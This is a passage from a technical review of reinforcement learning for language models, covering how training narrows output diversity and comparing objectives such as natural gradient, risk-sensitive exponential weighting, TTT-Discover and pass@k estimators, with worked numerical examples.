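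A different learning rule removes the effect altogether. The natural gradient adjusts each update for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives its closed form for softmax policies, which multiplies each old probability by the exponential of the step size times the action's value, then rescales. With one step per episode the value is just the reward, so the log-ratio obeys

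d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = Rᵢ − Rⱼ

The probabilities no longer appear in this equation, so only the difference in reward matters. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that equally good outcomes therefore keep the same ratio forever. In the example, when D reaches 0.5, A is at 0.31, B at 0.16 and C at 0.03, so A is still twice as common as B. D also becomes common much sooner, because its log-ratio to A grows at a rate of 9 from the start instead of 0.09. The abstract of Sinha and colleagues describes this equation rather than the one in their theorem.

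Sampling noise is a separate cause. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, studied the natural gradient for a choice between two actions with noisy rewards. They split the movement of the policy into three terms, which they name after forces in population genetics:

- Selection moves the policy towards the better action, in proportion to the difference in average reward.
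- Mutation moves it away from certainty, towards an even mixture.
- Random drift scatters it, more strongly when rewards are noisy or the learning rate is high.

When the two actions are equally good, selection stops but drift continues. A single run can therefore move towards either action by chance, even under a rule that favours neither. The objective gives tied outcomes the same value, but noise makes one of them more probable, and the plain softmax gradient then widens the gap.

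An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows how severe the combined effect can be. An agent moved through a grid with two end points of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Trained using GRPO with an entropy term, the agent reached both early on, but by the end of training it went to the 35-path end point almost every time. Sinha and colleagues proposed dividing each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, and with this change the agent continued to reach both. The experiment used small groups and GRPO's normalisation, so it cannot show that the objective alone was responsible.

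The log-ratio equation also fails to hold under an entropy or KL penalty, although they say it does hold. An entropy term of strength τ replaces the reward R in the advantage with R − τ ln p, which gives rarer options a larger bonus. A KL penalty towards a reference policy replaces it with R − τ ln(p / p_ref), which gives a bonus to options that are rarer than in the reference. Either term can stop a ratio from growing, depending on its strength.

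### A proposal to change the advantage

An earlier Alignment Forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn, 2023), attributed the problem to the advantage itself, arguing that it lets an agent draw unlimited reinforcement from one kind of event. In the post's example, an agent chooses between "wedding", with a reward of 1, and "party", with a reward of 0.5. Its estimate of the average reward jumps to whatever reward it received last. Every time "wedding" follows "party", its reward exceeds the estimate by 0.5 and "wedding" becomes more probable, which can continue indefinitely.

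One proposal is to subtract the predicted reward of the action taken from the reward received, instead of subtracting the average over all actions. The update then shrinks to zero as the prediction becomes correct, so each action gains only a fixed amount. In simple cases, the final probability of each action is proportional to its starting probability times exp(R), where R is the action's reward. For two actions with rewards of 10 and 11 and equal starting probabilities, this gives 27% and 73%, whereas ordinary training would approach 0% and 100%.

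This rule would leave D with 98.9% in the four-outcome example and keep A twice as common as B. But the result depends on the units of reward. Dividing all the rewards by ten would reduce D to 2.4%. Ordinary expected-reward training has the same optimum in both cases.

Einhorn compared the modified rule with PPO by training a three-layer transformer on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, played against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned the best strategy, which was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. The modified rule did not settle on a single action, but its results varied between trials, convergence was very slow, and it may have been converging to a uniform policy regardless of reward. A planned comparison on language models did not get far enough to produce results.

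A reader of the post replied that the moving estimate caused the problem, not the definition of the advantage. That is a fair objection to the example, but fixing the estimate would not stop training from pushing the probability of "party" towards zero. Even with an exact average, "wedding" scores above the average until its probability reaches 1, because expected reward has no other optimum. The proposal changes where training ends. Turner later wrote that evidence had made him think learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

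### When an option no longer produces data

A policy trained on its own samples learns about an option only by trying it, which adds a difficulty that exact equations don't show. Suppose a faulty checker marks option B as wrong, and the checker is repaired only after B's probability has fallen to one in a million. With 16 samples per update, it would take 62,500 updates on average for B to appear again. Until then, there would be no direct evidence that B deserves a higher probability.

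*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes this loop in language models and adds that punishing errors does little to reverse it. When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, every other token's parameter rises in proportion to its own current probability. In the four-outcome example, penalising C raises A's parameter sixty times as much as D's. Most of the probability taken from C therefore goes to outcomes that were already common.

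They call the loss irreversible, which is too strong. A softmax policy never gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, and in a neural network, training on one problem can restore a method that the model had stopped using on another. Their estimate of how much would be lost is also doubtful. They fed a mathematics model the beginnings of reference solutions and found that its most likely next token matched the reference 83.8% of the time. From this they infer that collapse onto the top choice would eliminate about 16% of valid reasoning paths. But a token that differs from the reference may still express the same step.

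An option can also receive no reward in training but be valuable elsewhere. Barzdukas and colleagues first taught a small language model to respond as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A gave Bob's refusals no reward, so the model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because only Bob answered those.

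### Ray interference

Tasks compete in a similar way when one network learns several of them. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) identified a pattern in which an agent practises all the tasks together but learns them one at a time, with long plateaus in between. This happens only when the tasks share parameters, so that progress on one can damage performance on another, and the agent learns from its own behaviour, so that a task it rarely gets right provides little signal.

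Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Each situation has its own correct action, which earns 1, and the network shares a preference for one action over the other across both situations. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates, and write u = J(1 − J) for each. Then

dJ₁/dt = 2u₁² − u₁u₂

and the same holds for J₂ with the subscripts swapped. With success rates of 10% and 30%, J₂ rises at a rate of 0.069 while J₁ falls at 0.003. The task that is ahead improves and the other gets worse. Once the agent has mastered the leading task, u₂ is zero and the interference stops. But if J₁ has dropped to 1% by then, it recovers about eighty times more slowly than it would from 10%.

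In simulations that began with low success rates, a fifth of the runs went through a plateau, a period of almost no progress. The plateaus disappeared when each task had its own parameters, or when the training data came from random actions or correct examples. With eight tasks, each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found the same pattern in a 4-billion-parameter language model. They collected 256 mathematics problems that the model almost never solved and trained it either on these alone or together with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but progress then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. When the added problems had a 60% success rate instead, the model solved even fewer of the hard ones.

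They then reduced the experiment to one easy and one hard problem. When the easy problem was unrelated, progress on the hard one stalled. When the two were closely related, the model learned the hard problem, but more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. Part of the reason is that a group in which every answer fails gives no signal, so the easy problem supplies nearly all the updates. Including the opening of a human-written solution in the prompt helped, and produced the first successes on hard problems.

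### The dispute over what base models can already solve

These mechanisms bear on a dispute that began in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They reported that training with verifiable rewards raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large k to below the base model's. They took this as evidence that such training only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve and does not extend its reasoning ability.

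Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the decline occurs but dispute the inference drawn from it. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If a problem's success rate is p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. For k = 256, this factor is practically zero once p reaches one in eight. So if even one of eight samples for a problem is correct, pass@256 on that problem usually has little room to improve. Further updates on the problem still make the policy more concentrated, which can reduce its success on other problems. The paper calls such updates overtraining.

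However, a problem can produce one success in eight even when p is well below one in eight. If p is 1%, 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one success, and the problem's pass@256 is 92%, so it can still improve. Yuan and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the plausible values of p. Even then, 97% of the possible benefit for pass@256 lies in problems with no success in the group.

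Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, was trained for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems. The share of problems it answered correctly at least seven times out of eight grew from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

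In another experiment, the model was trained only on problems for which all eight of its answers were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more correct answers could lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. GRPO would learn nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so these runs used a fixed reward of −1 for each wrong answer. The gain from training on failures seems to conflict with the finding that penalties shift probability towards the most common outcomes. A likely explanation is that the most common answers to a hard problem are wrong, so penalising them frees probability for other answers.

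The trained model also solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model could solve. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a falling total does not rule out new abilities, because the total combines gains and losses. This is a sound objection to Yue and colleagues' argument, but it does not prove that training created new abilities. If the base model had a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems.

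Their remedy weights each problem by how much it can still add to pass@k and skips those that can add almost nothing. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while a standard policy gradient lowered it to 68.7%. Part of this difference came from reducing the weight on correct answers, which reached 74.6% by itself. The remedy's pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. Stopping training after five passes also avoided part of the drop in pass@256. These results come from one training set and one 7-billion-parameter model, and pass@k does not measure whether the correct solutions use different methods.

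### Strategy collapse

In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, improved for a while during training and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to a loss of distinct strategies. It occurred with GRPO and four variants of it, two of which penalised moving away from a reference policy.

They group answers into strategies by how training updates affect them, not by what the answers say. Two answers belong to the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if updates on all the other answers affect both in nearly the same way. To measure this, they compute the dot product between the gradients of each pair of answers' log-probabilities. On a set of mathematics problems, the resulting groups roughly matched the solution methods that another language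 model identified.

According to one theorem, after a short initial period, training very likely concentrates nearly all the probability for a given prompt on one strategy, provided that accuracy stays above zero and below 100% and the learning rate is small relative to answer length. Another theorem sets a minimum number of usable strategies, counted over the whole test set, that a given accuracy requires. According to Huang and colleagues, training eventually reduces the number of usable strategies below this minimum, and accuracy falls.

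They also derived a warning signal that measures how closely the gradients of the answers in a group align. It is close to 1 when the answers are unrelated, and they set the warning threshold at 1.013. In a GRPO run, the signal crossed this threshold well before accuracy fell. On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, concentration did not necessarily lead to a crash. They explain that the conditions of the second theorem do not hold when there are only four possible answers.

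To prevent the collapse, the researchers had another language model write four solution approaches for each training problem, then added a penalty that stops any one approach from growing much faster than the others. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose to 56.7%, compared with 43.3% for the best standard method. GRPO stayed at 43.3% when given the four approaches without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty mattered more than the approaches themselves. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over the best standard method were 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points on four benchmarks.

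The step from concentration to the crash is the weak point. A policy that solves every problem by one correct method has perfect accuracy, so concentration alone cannot lower accuracy. Something else must also go wrong, such as the surviving strategy being a bad one. In the 20-pass run by Yuan and colleagues, pass@256 fell but pass@1 held steady, and in the direct count of methods by Yu and colleagues, GRPO kept most of the larger model's modes. Training often narrows a model's behaviour without bringing it close to a single strategy.

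## Objectives that weight outcomes exponentially by reward

In the four-outcome example, ordinary training gives D only a weak first push, because the policy produces D once in a hundred samples. An exponential objective can make that push about ten times stronger without changing any reward. It also makes training push A and B down from the start.

### The risk-seeking objective

The exponential objective replaces each reward R with exp(βR), averages the results over the policy's outcomes, and converts the average back to the scale of the rewards:

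J_β(π) = (1/β) ln E[ exp(βR(y)) ]

The risk parameter β controls how much weight J_β gives to the highest rewards. J_β approaches the expected reward as β approaches zero, and the highest reward the policy can earn as β grows. A negative β would emphasise the worst outcomes.

The gradient keeps the usual policy-gradient form, with a new advantage:

A_β(y) = (1/β) ( exp(βR(y)) / E[exp(βR)] − 1 )

The fraction is the outcome's weight, and the weights average 1 over the policy's samples. With β = 0.5, the example looks like this:

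| Outcome | Probability | Weight | Advantage | Push at β = 0.5 | Push under expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.92 | −0.55 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.92 | −0.28 | 0 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.33 | −1.35 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| D | 0.01 | 48.5 | +95.1 | +0.95 | +0.09 |

D's weight is more than 48 times the average. A and B earn the mean reward, so training on expected reward neither raised nor lowered them, but their weight of 0.54 is well below 1, so training now pushes them down. It pushes A down more strongly than C, even though C earns less, because A is so common.

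For a single prompt, this objective has the same best policy as ordinary training on the transformed reward exp(βR), so always producing D is still optimal. Dividing by the average still affects training, because it caps each outcome's weight at one divided by that outcome's probability. The effect of a given β depends on the units of reward, because dividing every reward by ten and multiplying β by ten leaves the weights unchanged.

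These figures use the true average. When the trainer estimates it from a group of 16 samples, no weight can exceed 16. If the group contains one D and fifteen As and Bs, D's weight is 13.7. But most groups of this size contain no D, and the objective can amplify D only after it has been sampled.

### Escaping a common but mediocre option

In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a training method called Risk-Sensitive GRPO on this objective. It replaces GRPO's advantage with the new one and leaves the rest of the training loop almost unchanged. They argue that a language model begins reinforcement learning with strong tendencies from its earlier training, so ordinary updates tend to improve an acceptable solution close to its current behaviour instead of finding a better one far from it.

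They illustrated the problem with a choice among 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The rewards had two peaks, at 0.6 and 1.0, and the policy started with its probability concentrated on the lower one. Training settled at 0.6 when β was below 4, including at zero, and reached 1.0 when β was 4 or more.

One of their lemmas shows that if some action is neither the best nor the worst, there are policies for which an ordinary update lowers the probability of the best action. For example, suppose a policy produces A 90% of the time, C 9.9% and D, the best action, 0.1%. The mean reward is 0.91, so A is slightly above average. Its parameter gets a push of 0.081, nine times the 0.009 that D's gets. Both parameters rise, but D becomes rarer because the probabilities must sum to 1. With exponential weighting at β = 0.5, the pushes are −0.086 for A and +0.17 for D, so D becomes more common.

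A second lemma states that a large enough β always raises the probability of the best action. The proof gives a value that is sufficient:

β = ln(1 / p*) / Δ

Here p* is the probability of the best action and Δ is the gap between its reward and the next-best reward. For the original four-outcome policy, this comes to 0.51. The condition is stricter than necessary. In the experiment with 100 actions, it would guarantee success at β = 4 only if the policy already chose the best action 20% of the time.

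According to a third lemma, raising β beyond some point slows learning. The four-outcome example shows this:

| β | Objective for the starting policy | Push on D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 3.65 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 7.70 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 9.54 | 0.10 |

Once D accounts for nearly all of the average, a larger β cannot raise its share much further, and the factor 1/β shrinks the update. At β = 10, the update toward D is almost as weak as under expected reward. All three lemmas concern one exact update, so they don't cover outcomes that the trainer never samples.

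### Results on mathematics problems

With 0/1 rewards, the exponential weighting gives hard prompts more influence on training and easy prompts less. Suppose the model answers each of two prompts 16 times, getting one answer right on the hard prompt and 15 on the easy one. When training only subtracts the mean reward, the absolute values of the 16 advantages sum to 1.9 for both prompts. With exponential weighting at β = 2, the sum is 4.3 for the hard prompt and 0.9 for the easy one.

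Jiang and colleagues trained five language models and tested them on six sets of competition-style mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in percent, for three of the models:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-Sensitive GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
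| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

The gains in pass@32 did not lower pass@1. For these three models, GRPO's pass@k fell below the untrained model's once k exceeded 256, while Risk-Sensitive GRPO's stayed above it. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Risk-Sensitive GRPO also fell below the untrained model at large k. Two methods that target pass@k directly reached a higher pass@32 than Risk-Sensitive GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (51.0% and 49.8%) but a lower pass@1.

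The improvement came from problems that GRPO never solved. On 8% of problems, accuracy was zero with GRPO and above zero but no more than 40% with Risk-Sensitive GRPO, while only 3% moved the other way. Risk-Sensitive GRPO was somewhat less reliable on easy problems, with 3% of problems falling from perfect accuracy to between 60% and 100% and 1% doing the reverse.

The evidence for greater diversity is weaker. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the model trained with Risk-Sensitive GRPO gave more distinct final answers than the GRPO model, and Jiang and colleagues infer that its reasoning was more varied. But a competition problem normally has one correct answer, so most of the additional answers were wrong. The number of distinct answers does not measure how many correct methods the model used.

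With larger values of β, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average training reward rose more slowly. A value of 2 gave the best balance. On pass@1, keeping β constant at 2 did at least as well as lowering β over time, switching to expected reward partway through, or using a larger β for harder prompts.

Others have since used the objective elsewhere. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) applies it to models that search for a formula to fit data. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) adapts it to diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes, and makes the advantage depend on how much of the text the model has already revealed.

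### TTT-Discover

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, a method that trains a language model on one scientific or engineering problem and returns the best solution it finds at any point in the run. The average quality of the attempts does not matter. The trained policy is not needed afterwards, whereas a mathematics model must go on to solve new problems.

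They give the example of a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, whose fastest known version runs in 2,000 microseconds. Finding a version that takes 1,900 might require a breakthrough, yet a reward based on speed would be almost the same for both. Training to maximise expected reward therefore does little to favour the faster one.

TTT-Discover uses the exponential objective without the factor 1/β, so increasing β doesn't shrink the update the way it does in Risk-Sensitive GRPO. Choosing β is difficult, however. Early in a run, a few attempts are far better than the rest, and a large β makes training unstable. Later, the improvements become tiny, and a small β gives them almost no extra weight.

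The method therefore sets β separately for each group of attempts. The weights define a distribution over the group with the same exponential form as the optimum under a KL penalty. A search procedure raises β until the KL divergence between this distribution and a uniform one reaches ln 2, which is the divergence that would result from splitting all the weight equally among half the attempts.

If one attempt in a group of 64 beats the others and the others tie, it receives about 31% of the total weight, regardless of its margin. Like GRPO's normalisation, the adaptive rule keeps the relative spacing of rewards within a group and discards their absolute size.

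The second component is an archive of earlier solutions. Each group of attempts starts from one archived solution, which the model tries to improve. A rule called PUCT, adapted from game-playing programs, chooses the starting point s with the highest score:

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the highest reward from any attempt that started from s, or the reward of s itself if the search has not used it yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the number of expansions so far, n(s) is the number from s or its descendants, and c sets the strength of exploration. The second term falls each time the search uses s, so the search also chooses solutions it has used less often.

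Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 training steps of 512 attempts each, at a cost of about $500 per problem. As a control, they drew the same number of independent samples from the untrained model:

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
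| TriMul kernel on an H100 processor, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest AHC039 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest AHC058, millions of points (higher is better) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

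The method set records on the first four. It set no record on the fifth, on a second kernel competition, or on circle packing, where it matched the best known results. Plain sampling also beat the earlier record on the Erdős problem, so the model and the number of attempts contributed to that result along with training.

### Stored solutions or the policy?

To separate the components, Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the TriMul kernel task with parts of the method removed. The number of attempts stayed the same:

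| Training | Choice of starting solution | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | PUCT | 1,203 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | Usually the best so far, sometimes random | 1,329 |
| Exponential, constant β = 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Expected reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | No reuse | 5,274 |
| Expected reward | No reuse | 5,329 |
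| None | No reuse | 5,352 |

The archive made the largest difference. Without any training, it cut the best runtime by 61%, while exponential training without the archive cut it by only 1.5%. When added to the archive, exponential training cut the runtime by a further 42%, compared with 4% for training on expected reward. The objective therefore made a large difference only when the model could build on earlier solutions. Each row comes from a single run on one task, and the researchers acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

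The likely explanation is that a policy starting from a good kernel needs to find only the next improvement, whereas one starting from nothing must write an excellent kernel in a single attempt. It may never sample such a kernel, in which case the weighting has nothing to amplify.

TTT-Discover can tolerate a narrower policy than a method with no memory, because variety can also come from its archive. The archive keeps solutions that the policy has stopped producing from scratch, and a policy that always makes the same kind of edit can still reach different results from different starting points.

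The archive's variety is limited, though, because everything in it came from the policy. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), search systems built on Gemini models eventually lost variety in their high-scoring runs. An archive also keeps the policy itself varied only if training continues to use it. *EliteReplay* tested this on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. The model averaged 9.1 distinct correct strategies in 128 attempts when it trained on a diverse archive throughout reinforcement learning, but 3.0 when it trained on the archive first and then switched to GRPO. GRPO without the archive also averaged 3.0.

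### Later work on test-time discovery

If stored solutions contribute so much, training the policy may not be worth the compute. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept TTT-Discover's archive and search rule but froze the model. Instead of being trained, the model wrote notes on which coding practices had worked and which ideas had raised the score, and the prompts for later attempts included the relevant notes.

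With gpt-oss-120b, the frozen model improved the Erdős bound from TTT-Discover's 0.380876 to 0.380862 and also scored better on two autocorrelation problems. With an 8-billion-parameter model, using notes took about 84% less computation than training. Combining notes with training was worse than using notes alone, and on one of the two problems tested it was worse than using neither.

This is a serious but limited challenge to the case for training. Liu and colleagues took the scores for training from the original papers instead of rerunning it, and many of the differences are very small. They also tested only mathematical constructions and left out the kernel task, where exponential training had helped most. Their second comparison, with ThetaEvolve, is less relevant to exponential weighting because that system trains with a GRPO-style objective, as *PACEvolve++* (2026) notes.

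*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponential objective only to a small model that proposes changes in plain language, while a larger frozen model writes the code. Training the small model raised the score on a puzzle about packing irregular pieces from 84.9 to 91.9, but improved the runtime of the TriMul kernel only from 1,257 to 1,226 microseconds. A larger proposing model reached 1,129 microseconds. TTT-Discover's published kernel took 1,262 microseconds in the same software environment, compared with 1,161 on the competition's own system, so small differences between the runtimes reported in different papers mean little.

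In the same study, showing the proposing model a second solution from the archive improved the kernel's runtime to 1,167 microseconds but lowered the packing score to 82.1, below the score without training.

*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) tested how strongly the reward should favour the very best attempts. Scores were scaled so that 0 was the baseline and 1 the best human result. A reward of 1 for setting a new record and 0 otherwise led to an average score of 0.29, while a graded reward that gave full credit for reaching the 70th percentile led to 1.03. New records are so rare that a model rewarded only for them seldom gets any signal. However, the graded reward also penalised poor attempts, so the lower threshold may not explain the whole gain.

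The best training length also seems to depend on the task. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two steps worked best on code-generation tasks with frequent, informative rewards, and that longer training narrowed the policy too much. It used ordinary GRPO with 320 attempts in total and no archive, so it does not show that TTT-Discover's 50 steps were too many.

### Using uncertainty to keep exploring

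Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, measured variety directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four of TTT-Discover's mathematics problems and sorted the correct programs into families by search algorithm or type of initial solution. By the end of training, TTT-Discover's entropy over families had fallen to between 0.5 and 0.7 bits, an effective number of about 1.5 families. One family accounted for 82% to 93% of the correct programs.

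The collapse is better read as evidence that exponential weighting does not preserve variety, because their TTT-Discover baseline already used it. They attribute the collapse to expected reward, which they say penalises variance, but expected reward does not depend on variance.

Their remedy, UG-TTT, rewards the model for exploring where its knowledge is incomplete. It trains five small sets of additional weights, called adapters, on top of one frozen model. At each token it compares the entropy of the adapters' averaged prediction with the average of their separate entropies:

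MI = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

Here K is the number of adapters, pₖ is the prediction of adapter k, p̄ is the average prediction and H is entropy. Suppose two adapters each give the same two tokens a 50% probability. The average prediction has the same entropy as each separate one, so MI is zero. If each adapter instead gives a different token a probability of 100%, the separate entropies are zero and MI is ln 2. This disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned and could be reduced by more experience.

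An attempt on which the adapters disagree strongly gets a bonus to its advantage. The bonus grows with β, and the adaptive rule raises β when the rewards in a group become similar, which often happens as the policy narrows. Another term in the objective keeps the adapters different from one another. In a test without that term, their disagreement nearly vanished within two rounds of training, and so did the bonus.

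Riaz and colleagues report final entropies of 1.1 to 1.7 bits for UG-TTT, or about two to three effective families. The best reward improved on three of the four problems and fell slightly on the Erdős problem. On circle packing it rose from 2.6302 to 2.6359, matching the best known result after only 384 attempts. Variety improved much more than reward did. Each problem was run only once, so the small differences in reward could be due to chance.

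### Early escape, late concentration

In the four-outcome example, the same weighting can move a policy away from A and B and then concentrate it on D. When D has a probability of 1%, its weight at β = 0.5 is 48.5, enough to overcome the dominance of A and B. Its weight falls to 1.98 when its probability reaches 50%, and to 1.11 at 90%. By then D is the common outcome, and the weights of the others are far below average.

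The weighting also barely distinguishes among the alternatives to D. When D reaches 50%, the advantages of A and C are −1.96 and −1.97, so training treats a fair answer almost exactly like a failed one. Under expected reward, the advantages would be about −4.4 and −5.4.

Training does not preserve a mix of equally good solutions either. Suppose D consists of two methods with the same reward, one with probability 0.6% and the other with probability 0.4%. If training follows the exact softmax gradient at β = 0.5, the first method is more than 70 times as likely as the second by the time their combined probability reaches 90%. Feedback during training still favours the more common of two outcomes with equal reward, and maximising expected reward produces nearly the same imbalance.

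An adaptive β keeps the weight concentrated on the best attempts for longer. As the attempts become more alike, the rule raises β until the weights are as uneven as before, so a kernel that is 1% faster than the others can get as much weight as one that is ten times faster. This allows TTT-Discover to keep making small improvements late in a run, but it also drives out solutions that are almost as good. That loss matters little to someone who needs only the fastest kernel, but someone who wants several good designs has to save them in the archive or add a term to the objective that rewards keeping them.

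## Objectives that reward the best of several attempts

The exponential objective needs a risk parameter whose effect depends on the units of reward, whereas best-of-k needs only a number of attempts. Someone who plans to run eight candidate programs through a test suite and keep one that passes can train for that situation by setting k = 8. Like exponential weighting, best-of-k favours rare successes, but with a fixed k its updates shrink once success becomes common.

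### The pass@k weight

The weight that Yuan and colleagues used to identify overtraining comes from differentiating pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is a problem's success rate:

∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

The factor (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail. An attempt affects the result only in that case, since one success is enough. Under expected reward the weight on ∇p is 1 at every success rate. Under pass@k it varies enormously:

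| Success rate p | Expected reward | Pass@8 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 7.9 | 91 |
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 37 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | about 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | about 0 |

With k = 8, the weight exceeds 1 only when p is below about 26%. A larger k gives very rare successes more weight, but the weight drops below 1 at a lower p.

The weight is a single number for the whole problem, so for any one problem the pass@k gradient points in the same direction as the pass@1 gradient, as Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) stress in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. A policy trained on one problem passes through the same mixtures of answers under both objectives, but at different speeds.

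In the version of the running example without D, A and B are both correct and C fails 9% of the time. The pass@8 weight is then less than a millionth, so training practically stops while A is still only twice as common as B. Training on expected reward would keep widening that gap. Pass@8 gives no credit for a second method, so B remains only because the updates have almost vanished.

### Estimating the gradient from a group

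The simplest way to train on best-of-k is to draw k answers and give all of them the reward of the best one. This is noisy, because a failed answer gets full credit whenever it shares a group with a good one. Walder and Karkhanis introduced PKPO (Pass@K Policy Optimization) in 2025. It draws a larger group of n answers and averages over every subset of size k. It works with both 0/1 and continuous rewards.

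Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, rederive the estimator and show that it needs no list of subsets. If the answers are sorted from worst to best, the credit for answer i is

[ C(i − 1, k − 1) rᵢ + Σ C(j − 2, k − 2) rⱼ ] / C(n, k)

where the sum runs over the answers j ranked above i. The first term counts the subsets in which answer i is the best, and the sum counts those in which it sits alongside a better answer j.

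PKPO also has a less noisy version, which credits each answer with how much it improves on the best of k − 1 others. The credit is zero if the answer is no better, and it is averaged over all choices of the others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) shows that this version gives the correct gradient on average, but that its advantages are never negative. Every update therefore raises the probability of some sampled answers without directly lowering that of any others, which adds noise.

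The obvious repair is to subtract the average credit of the other answers, as RLOO does with rewards. For best-of-k this makes the gradient wrong on average. Answer i affects the credit of the others, because they compete with it, so the baseline is no longer independent of answer i. Takashiro and colleagues instead recompute the other answers' credit as if answer i had never been in the group. They call this a leave-two-out baseline. For a group containing one each of C, A, B and D and k = 2, the methods give these advantages:

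| Answer | Reward | RLOO | PKPO | PKPO with leave-two-out baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | −4.00 | 0 | −3 |
| A | 1 | −2.67 | 0.33 | −3 |
| B | 1 | −2.67 | 0.33 | −3 |
| D | 10 | 9.33 | 9.33 | 9 |

In the last column, the failure C gets the same penalty as the fair answers A and B. The best answer in a pair is equally good on average whether the pair includes A, B or C, so best-of-2 does not favour a fair answer over a failed one in this group.

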